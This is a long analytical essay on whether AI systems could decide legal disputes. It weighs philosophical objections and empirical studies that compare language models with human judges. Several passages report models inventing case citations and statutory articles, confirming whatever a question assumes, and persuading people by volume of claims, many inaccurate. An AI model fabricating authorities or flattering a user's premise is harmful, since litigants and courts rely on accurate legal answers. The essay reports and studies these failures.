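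The researchers then looked for the source of the AI systems' advantage. The systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Persuasiveness also rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. That number accounted for 89% of the variation across the 13 groups compared, against only 75% for the number of *accurate* claims. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

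This is a problem for Volokh, because his contest works only if the panel tends to agree with sound opinions more than with unsound ones. Otherwise it measures the panel's persuadability, or how much its answer depends on the advocate's skill rather than the merits of the case. His machine's private comparison may largely avoid this problem, because the same skilled author writes for both the tenant and the landlord, so the skill may roughly cancel out. The skill does not cancel out when a program competes against human judges, so a program that sided with the wrong party could still win by offering three times as many reasons.

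Retired judges may resist such persuasion better than survey participants did. They would know the field, read at their own pace and look up the precedents, whereas the participants faced a stream of claims with nobody arguing the other side. The AI systems' 12.9-point effect also shrank to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But nobody has run the experiment on judges, so Volokh's confidence in his panel is a guess. The findings also suggest that the organisers could improve his contest by capping the length of opinions, checking every citation before the panel reads the opinions, and letting a lawyer for the losing side reply.

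The same doubt applies to human judges. The number of claims also predicted which people persuaded best, and many judges never had to win a blind contest. Volokh points out that in the United States the choice of judges usually rests on credentials, reputation and informal views of a candidate's past work.

### Symbols and rules

Even if a program passed the stricter contest, the philosopher John Searle's objection about symbols and meaning would still stand. It rests on a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English, and notes in Chinese arrive through a slot. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. His replies are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet he understands neither the notes nor his replies. If the notes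 were the tenant's evidence and his reply were a judgment in her favour, he would not know that she had won. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to every program, however good, but not to every machine. He regarded brains, including those of human judges, as machines that understand, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers might understand too. He also did not deny that a program could produce correct rulings, since he assumed that the replies from the room were correct.

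The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system. The man, the rulebook and the notes together might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as no single neuron in a judge's head understands the deposit statute. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese. His critics say that the man's head would then contain a second system that does understand, and the argument has gone on for decades.

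A court may not have to wait until we know whether machines can think. Volokh quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that question was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine moves through water whether or not we call it swimming. Opponents of machine judges must therefore also argue that a correct ruling is defective if its author did not understand it, a claim the Chinese room thought experiment gives no reason to believe.

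Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to it comes closer to supplying one. A landlord who has never heard of the 30-day limit for returning deposits, but has always returned them within a week out of habit, conforms to the statute without following it, because it plays no part in what he does. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes at length, doubt that an AI could ever follow a rule. On their reading of Wittgenstein, people learn what a rule requires from the social practice around it, and a rule-follower must also treat the rule as something that *ought* to guide conduct. An AI has had no childhood or adolescence in which to learn the practice.

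Volokh replies by imagining two judges, Hal and Robby. Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal just because it "follows rules".

This argument is convincing for cases like those in the contest, but less so for unfamiliar ones. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to count in twos and does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's answers up to 1,000 fitted the teacher's rule, but they also fitted a different one. Likewise, a program's rulings in ten thousand test cases may fit the statute, but they also fit countless other rules that would give a different ruling in the next case. A human judge's past rulings have the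 same weakness, but people trust her to apply the law to new cases as they would because she learned it much as other lawyers did. A machine that learned from human texts might share some of this tendency to apply rules as people do, but its makers could find out how much only by testing it on unfamiliar cases.

Kerr and Mathen's objection applies to any machine that has not lived among people, whatever its design, so only a robot with something like an upbringing could escape it. They deny such a machine the standing of a rule-follower, even if it generates correct legal outcomes every time. Human judges have the upbringing, but Volokh cites evidence that their feelings about litigants often affect their decisions in ways the rules do not authorise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who opposes machine judges himself, adds that judges need not belong to the community they judge, as colonial courts show.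 (Colonial courts are hardly an advertisement for outsiders, but they did decide cases.)

### Values and reasons

Lawyers often reason by analogy. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that claims about machines doing so rested on a poor account of analogy, which always involves a judgment of value. Suppose, for example, that one court has held that a landlord "sends" a letter by posting it, even if it goes astray, and another has held that pinning a notice to the door of the empty flat doesn't count as sending it. The e-mail to the disused address resembles both. A judge must decide which resemblance matters, and that depends on whether the deadline exists to give landlords a clear duty or to make sure that tenants hear in time.

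That is true of law at any date, but his verdict on machines concerned the programs of 2001. A later program could show that it has the ability he said they lacked by picking out the resemblances that matter and defending its choice. Human judges can do this, though they often disagree about the answer. Language models learn from a vast amount of text in which people argue about which resemblances matter, and they can produce such arguments themselves. Law students also begin by borrowing their values, which weakens the objection that a model only borrows its own.

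Who chooses the machine's values matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive AI could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. A company that supplied a country's machine judge would have a similar influence over every analogy in every court. Human judges get their values from many different places, so one judge's odd values do limited damage. This is a good reason not to give authority to a single machine, even if it is excellent at analogy.

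Ebrahimi Afrouzi would deny such a machine authority for a different reason. He objects that the "syntax monster" bases its rulings on correlations alone, however well the rulings read. Volokh asks only that a machine judge give reasons that support its decision, not that those reasons produced it. To Ebrahimi Afrouzi, this is like deciding a case by the positions of the planets and then attaching a good legal argument.

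Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the losing party has reason to care where an argument came from, even if the argument is good. In many cases, he says, several outcomes are defensible and none is right in advance. The outcome becomes right partly because it comes from a process that people have reason to accept. He thinks they can accept a process that decides by reasons, but not one that decides by correlations. A human judge could fix this problem by considering each case afresh, but then the machine would have saved no work.

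He asks a judge for very little justification. "There is a rule that says so" is enough, because a rule is at least the kind of thing that can justify a decision, and he concedes that even a tyrant's whim would pass. He grants the machine perfect accuracy, a grasp of meaning and possibly consciousness, but he denies that its rulings should count as valid in any legal system worth having. He applies this even to simple matters. In some countries judges already copy payment orders from software, and he thinks lawyers should challenge these orders. Readers who see no harm in an automatic order to pay an overdue bill may take this as a reason to doubt his premise.

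Human judges may not meet even this low standard. Volokh suspects that people often cannot say why they believed a witness, because their networks of neurons produce a reaction that they explain only later. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that neurons should be compared with a computer's circuits, and a judge's conscious reasoning with the machine's statistical processing. At that level, he argues, judges do use rules and values. Juries trouble him more because they give no reasons at all. He sketches several answers but admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

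His reply about neurons also suggests the strongest objection to his argument. If reasoning can arise from cells that know nothing about law, it might also arise from statistical training. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that no truthful description of what the machine does can go higher than correlation. But when researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, they found an intermediate step, Texas, that looks like a simple inference. A model might get from "30 days" and "day 29" to "in time" in a similar way. The rule would then be part of the basis for its decision, which is all his standard requires.

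Outsiders could also look for signs of this. The ruling should change if they move the landlord's e-mail from day 29 to day 31, but not if they change only his name. Volokh suggests using such paired cases to detect prejudice, and remarks that nobody can reliably run them on a human judge. Passing these tests would not satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who holds that an AI only ever predicts what people will regard as correct. In his view, a model that used the 30-day rule would use it to predict a judge's answer, not as a reason to decide either way. Higher accuracy would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how the machine uses the rule.

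His argument covers only AI that works from correlations in data. He sets aside a general AI with a mind of its own as science fiction, and does not address whether one could be a valid judge.

### The whole of a judge's work

Paar objects more broadly that AI is structurally unsuited to finding facts, assessing them under the law and giving reasons. She considers these differences in kind, which more computing power or data would not remove. In her account, a judge hearing witnesses keeps adjusting her questions to their answers and checks what they say against her own experience of the world. Facts and law also shape each other throughout a case. The judge asks when the tenant took her photographs because the carpet's condition matters under the statute, and the answer may raise a new question about the statute. For Paar, the written reasons must come out of this process, so a text produced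 without it is not a judgment, even if it reads like one.

Some of her evidence is about particular systems and may become outdated. She notes that a model has no information about events after its training data ends, but letting it search for documents partly solves that problem. She also says that AI tends to apply average solutions to unusual cases, but tests can measure how strong that tendency is in a given system. Other parts of her argument would apply to any machine without feelings. She holds that a judge interprets a frightened witness by drawing on shared human experience, and that a machine that has never felt fear can only classify the witness's outward signs.

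The standard set for the machine may be higher than the one judges meet. Paar accepts that people are unreliable at reading feelings from faces and voices, and that courts have no dependable way to check who has read them correctly. If so, it is hard to show that shared experience makes human judges accurate. It may still make them kinder, or make the tenant feel that someone has heard her, but a court would have to value those benefits separately from accuracy.

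Paar believes that anything with all the necessary abilities could in principle be a judge, because constitutions do not reserve the office for humans as such. The obstacle is that democracies have built their idea of judging around the way people think, and she says that they could change it only by rethinking law itself. The strongest reply starts from her own explanation that constitutions assume human judges because the people who wrote them had no alternative. If the job was designed around humans because they were the only candidates, its design does not show that a machine would do it badly, though it does show that a legislature which appointed a machine would be changing the job as well as filling it.

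### What one thinks law is

Some lawyers might welcome that change. Textualists hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words, whatever its drafters privately intended. Jack Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that anyone who consistently believes this must want machine judges. He imagines a new democratic republic, founded in 2030, in which elected people write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI in advance whether something they plan to do is legal, and it must follow its answer if the matter later comes to trial. The landlord could ask whether an e-mail to the old address would count before sending it. The country would need no case law, human judges or lawyers.

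Textualists give several reasons for their view, including democracy, legitimacy and fair notice. Kieffaber contends that predictability underlies all of them. Judge.AI is perfectly predictable, so a textualist has to call this country a utopia. Anyone who calls it a dystopia relies on a moral view about what law should achieve and so, he says, is not a textualist.

Kieffaber asks readers to assume that Judge.AI works, so his story is no evidence that anyone could build it. The story also assumes that words have meanings exact enough for a machine to apply with mathematical accuracy. That is plausible for "30 days", but "reasonable wear" has no exact meaning. Judge.AI could still give the same answer about the same stain every time, and landlords would learn what to expect. But they would be predicting from the machine's consistent behaviour, not from the words of the statute. Kieffaber himself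 refuses to count a despot's regular behaviour as predictability in the sense that matters, because he wants results that people can deduce from a written rule.

A textualist can also avoid choosing between moralism and machines. She might care about predictability and still insist that the words of the statute be the judge's actual reason for the decision. She could hold this view without any theory of what is morally good. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would then trouble her even in the dispute about 30 days, because on his account a machine that only predicts what a faithful reader would say is not itself reading faithfully.

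Other ideas of law lead to other answers. If law is a practice in which people owe one another reasons, the source of a ruling matters as much as its content, so Volokh's contest leaves out something essential. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, by contrast, defined law as prophecies of what the courts will do. By that definition, a program that predicted judges' decisions perfectly would capture all of the law. But if the program replaced the judges, the only decisions left to predict would be its own.

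## How accurately do current systems apply legal rules?

Several small experiments similar to Volokh's blind contest have produced results that seem to contradict each other. In an American experiment, an AI model applied the law correctly every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. In a Polish examination for people who decide disputes over public contracts, every model failed the written part.

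### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The American experiment began without AI. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a realistic file on an invented car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver crashed while giving a friend a lift, and the injured friend sued. The crash happened in Kansas or Nebraska, but the court sat in a third state. American states have different accident laws, so each judge had to decide which state's law applied, which lawyers call choice of law. The answer could determine whether the passenger's damages were capped.

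Some judges were told they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were told they sat in South Dakota, where a standard directs courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A 1992 South Dakota decision, published by Justia, shows how the two can lead to different results. A group of South Dakota residents had chartered a bus from a South Dakota company to a tournament in Arkansas, and one of them fell on the bus steps during a stop in Missouri. Wyoming's rule would have led to Missouri law, but the South Dakota courts applied South Dakota law.

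In the experiment, too, the driver and passenger shared a home state but crashed in another, so Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard pointed to different states' laws. Klerman and Spamann also swapped the two states and varied whether the driver or the passenger was the more sympathetic party. This gave eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each.

The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran later gave language models the same problem in their paper *Silicon Formalism*. They report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, chose the legally correct law in 100% of its answers, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, whichever state the court sat in. Some of the other models strayed from the law much as the judges had. Posner and Saran think successive models are clearly moving towards applying the law as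 written without mistakes. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner added in an April 2026 lecture that the human judges had also occasionally got the facts wrong.

### What the judges' 52% means

The problem has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also average 50%, with 100% in Wyoming and 0% in South Dakota, so an average near 50% doesn't show that the judges were guessing. Many judges seem to have leaned toward the law of the place of the accident. In their summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman say that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead.

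Whether that counts as an error depends on how one reads the standard, which asks a judge to weigh a dispute's connections with each state, including the place of the accident. Posner and Saran count every departure from the expected answer as an error, because the original study did, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using discretion that the standard grants. Similarly, two judges could disagree about reasonable wear on a carpet without either misreading the statute.

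Discretion cannot excuse everything, though, since Wyoming's rule leaves very little of it. The library database EBSCO has an abstract of the article by Klerman and Spamann according to which judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. So nearly a quarter went astray where the law was clear. (These figures are hard to square with 52% overall. If the two groups were the same size, the judges under the standard would have had to score about 27%, and with a gap that wide the published article would hardly have found only weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The two papers probably count something differently.)

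In an early version of their study, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap, which suggests where some of the departures came from. They found no sign that judges favoured the more sympathetic party, but they did find some leaning towards plaintiffs. A judge who dislikes damages caps may believe it is just to pick the law that avoids one, but Wyoming's rule gives her no authority to choose the law for that reason.

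The judges also worked under different conditions from those in a real court, where a law clerk might have drafted the analysis and the losing side could have appealed. Nobody outside the experiment would read their decisions. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often American courts get choice of law wrong.

GPT-5's 100% also calls for caution, because it covers variations on only one accident. Researchers had published the original experiment years before GPT-5 appeared, so the problem may have been in its training text. Testing the model on new accidents in other states would be an easy way to find out. Posner himself wonders whether perfect consistency is desirable in a judge, a doubt that goes back to a war-crimes experiment with an older model in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). But the result is impressive as a measure of accuracy. GPT-5 made no errors in picking the right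 test for the state and applying it to the facts, even when the facts changed places.

### The Polish examination

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the written parts of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The chamber hears disputes about public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a city wrongly rejected its bid. Human candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts, and finally attend an interview. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The team did not know the questions beforehand, kept to the time limits and submitted whatever the models produced.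 The official examiners marked the answers by their usual standards.

Human candidates had to rely on memory, but the models could use a collection of past rulings and commentary. Software split these texts into short passages, found those that matched a question in wording or meaning, and gave them to the model with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, had raised GPT-4.1's score from 78% to 88% on questions from earlier years.

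On exam day, GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because Anthropic's request limit left the team with answers to only 30 questions, of which 20 were correct. The average was 61%. The study's other average, 72%, comes from a rerun after the exam with a simpler search. The examiners were unimpressed because they thought a person with all the legal texts to hand would score perfectly.

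The models did much worse on the written judgments. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. Karp and colleagues put the models' average accuracy on substance below 40%, but the examiners' marks for substance work out at only about 21% of those available. All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, citing articles that do not exist or real ones that were irrelevant. One examiner said GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". The 2023 bar-exam results had already shown a milder form of this gap. GPT-4 beat the average American candidate on multiple-choice questions, but its essays were harder to rank.

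Claude reached a largely correct result in its exam paper but could not justify it. The Polish examiners give the result little weight and look mainly for the right provisions, properly applied. *Silicon Formalism* reports only whether a model chose the right state's law. Claude might have scored fairly well if the Polish examiners had also graded only the result.

Scores from human experts are not exact measurements. Karp and colleagues report that the examiners criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case needed one. At least one of these criticisms, or the report of it, must be wrong. The models' marks were so far below the pass mark, however, that this hardly changes the result.

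In the same study, the models did very well on simple formal questions. Before considering the merits, a Polish adjudicator has to check things such as whether the appeal arrived on time and whether the company paid the right fee. In a test on 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 extracted the dates, fees and other details with about 98% accuracy, and ordinary program code then worked out the deadline. A system like this could almost certainly handle the landlord's 30 days. However, only 4% of the appeals in the sample were late, so the test contained few chances to make the most damaging mistake, letting a late appeal through or throwing out a timely one.

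### Who marks the answers

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about written judgments. Five models and a lawyer with one year's experience each did five tasks, including writing the court's judgment, based on the case of a hotel guest who found an insect in her drink. The lawyer had six hours per task. Fifty law students then rated the results for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that one set came from a person.

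The students rated the models' judgments above the lawyer's, and Anthropic's Claude 3 highest. About half of them thought a human had written Claude's judgment, while only a quarter thought so of the lawyer's. But the lawyer did far better than the models at another part of the task, which was to find at least five relevant Indian cases. Hemrajani checked every case the models offered and found that each one was either invented or irrelevant.

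| Study | What the models did | Models | Who judged the answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silicon Formalism* | Chose between two states' laws | GPT-5 and others | Comparison with the expected answer | GPT-5 100%, judges 52% |
| Karp and colleagues | Wrote a judgment under Polish procurement law | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik | Official examiners | 37, 30 and 8 out of 100 |
| Hemrajani | Wrote a judgment under Indian consumer law | Five models available in April 2024 | Law students | Models rated above a junior lawyer |

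Progress between model generations cannot explain why the Indian and Polish results differ, because the models in the Polish exam were newer and did worse. It may explain part of GPT-5's success, given that some other models failed on the same accident case. Language probably matters, since these models are trained mostly on English, but it doesn't fully explain the difference either. Bielik was trained mainly on Polish and came last, though it was also by far the smallest model.

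A model trained on a great deal of text about one country's law may apply that law to questions about another country. The Australian law firm Allens saw this when it tested several models on Australian questions in 2025. The models also tended to confirm whatever the question assumed. A tenant who asked such a model why her landlord had missed his 14-day deadline might get a fluent explanation, even though the law where she lives gives him 30 days.

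Differences in task and marking seem to explain most of the conflict. In the accident case, the subjects knew the question and chose between two answers. The Polish candidates had to work out what the dispute was about, which is where GPT-4.1 went wrong. The Indian study used simple facts and well-established law, and its raters were students who compared the models with one novice lawyer, whose work they criticized as too brief. Hackenburg and colleagues found that texts with more claims are more persuasive, and a similar effect may have helped the models here.

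A legal test score can depend heavily on who marks it. Karp and colleagues gave the Polish papers to another model, GPT-4o, together with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points where the examiners had awarded 37, 30 and 8. For legal provisions, the examiners gave every paper zero out of 30, while GPT-4o gave every paper 28. Many AI tests use a model as the marker because people are slow and expensive, so a high score on a legal test means little unless the reader knows whether people or a model marked it.

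Even experts in a legal subject can prefer machine-written answers to those of their colleagues. Salinas (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions on contract law and answered some of them. The professors then compared human and machine answers without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They preferred the machine's answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons (University of Copenhagen, 2026). They also flagged 3.5% of the machine answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. These were short answers about basic American law, written in English, which is about as favourable a setting as a language model could have.

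### Tests closer to legal work

Exams and teaching questions resemble only part of what lawyers and judges do. OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to ordinary practice. It sets tasks from 44 occupations, including law, and experienced professionals compare the model's finished document with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The model wins when a professional prefers its document. That preference is useful to know for a memo or a contract, but a professional can prefer a memo whose advice would later fail in court.

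*JusticeAxis* (October 2026) tests how models judge real criminal cases, using court records and recordings. It compares each model's judgment with three reference texts written by lawyers to place it on a scale from rigid rule application to discretion without any legal basis. This avoids a weakness of the accident experiment, where any use of discretion could count as an error. Larger and smaller models failed in different ways. The researchers then built a system that maps the legal elements of a case and draws on experience from earlier ones, which closed part of the gap. The test covers only past criminal cases, and the researchers offer the system as a decision aid, not as a court.

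Another difficulty is that models can give different answers to questions that lawyers have never settled. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* examines whether a party to a contract must keep its promise or may break it and pay for the loss. American lawyers have argued about this since Holmes, so a model that favors either view isn't simply wrong. Rizner reports that models differ on the question and concludes that whoever chooses a model is now making a legal judgment. A court that bought a model would be adopting its position, perhaps without noticing.

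Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software. OpenAI runs GDPval and sells some of the models it ranks. These commercial interests are a good reason to want independent tests, though they don't make the findings false. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* suggests that public bodies could run such tests if funding allows, and names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a candidate.

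### Cases that do not exist

The most notorious mistake of legal AI is the invented citation. Language models make it because they have no built-in list of real cases and write citations as they write everything else, by predicting the next token. Citations have a regular form, usually with two names, a court and a year. If a case is famous, its citation appears so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. If the case is obscure, the model can still predict the form, but it fills in names and numbers that only look plausible.

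Hemrajani suspects that the models were trained on very little Indian consumer law, because few Indian legal materials are publicly available in digital form. The instructions also required at least five cases, so a model with only one real case to cite would have to make up the rest to comply. GPT-4 cited a case called "Neelkanth Venkatesh", which the students searched for and could not find.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often current systems invent cases. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier study of commercial research tools, including products from Lexis and Westlaw, that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The study counted any fabricated or false statement as a hallucination, so the rate for invented cases alone would be lower, and the tools have changed since. In its 2025 test, Allens found that citations were better on average than a year before, but every model still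 produced some that were wrong or fictional.

Court records can't show how often lawyers who use AI file fabricated citations. According to the University of Chicago Law School, American courts are receiving more filings with such citations and have punished some of the lawyers responsible. But these are only the filings that somebody caught. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many fabricated citations went unnoticed and how many lawyers used AI without this problem, and nobody counts either.

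A model invents fewer citations when it has documents to search, because it can copy a real citation instead of predicting one. It can still invent some, since it writes the final text itself. The Polish systems had a library of rulings and commentary, yet one of them cited an Article 514(4) of the procurement law that does not exist. A simple program that looked up every cited article after the model had finished would have caught this error. Any court or law firm that uses these tools could easily add such a check.

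The errors that such a check misses are harder to deal with. The models also misread Article 107(3), which restricts adding documents to a bid after the deadline, and a lookup would have approved the citation because the article exists. GPT-4.1 quoted genuine rulings that had little to do with the case. A lookup also can't detect that the model left out a decision it should have cited. In the dispute over the landlord's e-mail, a draft judgment might correctly cite the case in which the court held that posting a letter counts as sending it, but leave out the case about the notice pinned to the door.

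Catching errors like these means reading the sources and understanding the dispute, which is most of the work that the machine was supposed to save. A second model might do some of the reading, but GPT-4o, even when given the correct analysis, awarded nearly full marks for provisions that the examiners considered worthless. Even the Polish examiners admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound at first glance, and they found the flaws only when they read more closely.

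## What do current systems do when the law leaves room for judgment?

Examiners can count errors only where the law gives one answer. Many disputes have two defensible answers, or a single answer that seems unfair to the person in court. For those disputes, researchers instead study what influences the decision, such as whether being likeable or having the better advocate helps a party.

### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

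The best-known experiment began with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether an earlier decision, or precedent, supported or opposed the ruling under appeal. They also varied whether the case materials portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no bearing on the legal issue. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions (a 2 × 2 design).

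The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools, using the same case. Unlike the judges, the students followed precedent rather than sympathy for the defendant. They also read the documents in a different pattern and gave different reasons for their decisions.

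Posner and Saran then gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided it much as the students had. Precedent strongly affected its rulings, but sympathy did not. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes how they tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. The model's responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

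According to that summary, which Claude wrote from the paper and Posner and Saran edited lightly, the model's formalism comes from its architecture, and AI "by its nature" cannot supply human judgment. The experiment cannot support so broad a conclusion because it tested one model with a limited set of prompts.

The results for human judges are also uncertain. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight to each, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Spamann and Klöhn also describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have read it more accurately than a model that gave it a great deal.

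A larger experiment supports the finding about precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including China, France and India. They could barely detect any effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. It was also smaller than the effect of an "anchor", a short, medium or long prison sentence that the judges happened to see before choosing their own. The finding about sympathy is less consistent, since Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect in their car-accident case. Sympathy may matter to judges only in some kinds of case.

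### Law or justice

One appeal is weak evidence of how models handle fairness in general. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with the just result. They compared about 50,000 decisions by three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), members of the public, and legal professionals including judges.

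The people balanced the two considerations, but the models followed whichever one they were instructed to follow. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute sent his list on day 31 because he had spent the previous week in hospital. A human judge might follow the deadline but look hard for a lawful exception. If this pattern held, a model told to apply the law would simply enforce the deadline, and the same model told to be fair might give the deadline no weight.

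Katz and Zamir also tried to change the decisions through prompting. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy for a party, or asking them to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalistic. Posner and Saran had tried both prompts with GPT-4o without success, so their effect evidently varies with the case or the model. Even with these prompts, the models remained far more rigid than people.

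Similar behaviour appears outside the courtroom. *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments about contracts in which the other party falls into real hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or agreed to share the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

The models' decisions varied much less than people's in the Katz and Zamir experiments. Consistency is usually a virtue in a court, because whether a tenant gets a deposit back shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports an experiment in which 123 retired judges and several models chose sentences for two invented crimes, one a rape and the other an act of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges', and they were closer to the judges' average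 than the judges' own sentences typically were. The paper suggests that well-prompted models may therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

This inference depends on the average being close to the correct sentence. If three judges choose four, six and eight years, the average is six, and the judges are on average 1.3 years away from it. A program that always chose seven would be only one year away, so it would do better than the judges on this measure without considering the crime at all. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and call the average a minimal benchmark. If judges as a group sentence too harshly, a model that stays close to their average will also sentence too harshly, and more consistently than they do.

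### The party with the better advocate

Judges are supposed to listen to argument, a principle lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Listening would be pointless if nothing the parties said could change the judge's mind, but a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate isn't deciding the case on its merits. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far language models tend to side with the more skilful advocate.

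Suttle and Lillis needed hard cases, so they chose 15 in which at least one appellate judge had dissented. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always by different advocates, and named the winner. Suttle and Lillis repeated this 24,000 times across 20 judge models or settings.

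They assigned advocates to sides at random. A strong advocate therefore had the better side of a case about as often as a weak one did, and if advocacy made no difference, each should have won about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge model's pairwise persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, then p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The lowest possible value is 0, when the advocates win equally often, and the highest is 0.5, when one of them always wins. Adding 0.5 to p₂ gives the stronger advocate's share of wins. To get an overall figure for a judge model, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

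Every judge model was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Overall, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A low score, however, may mean either that the judge model has formed its own view of the case or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help to separate these explanations. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they let the model decide without any arguments and then gave it a single argument for the opposite result.

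| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order was swapped | Changed its answer after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
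| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

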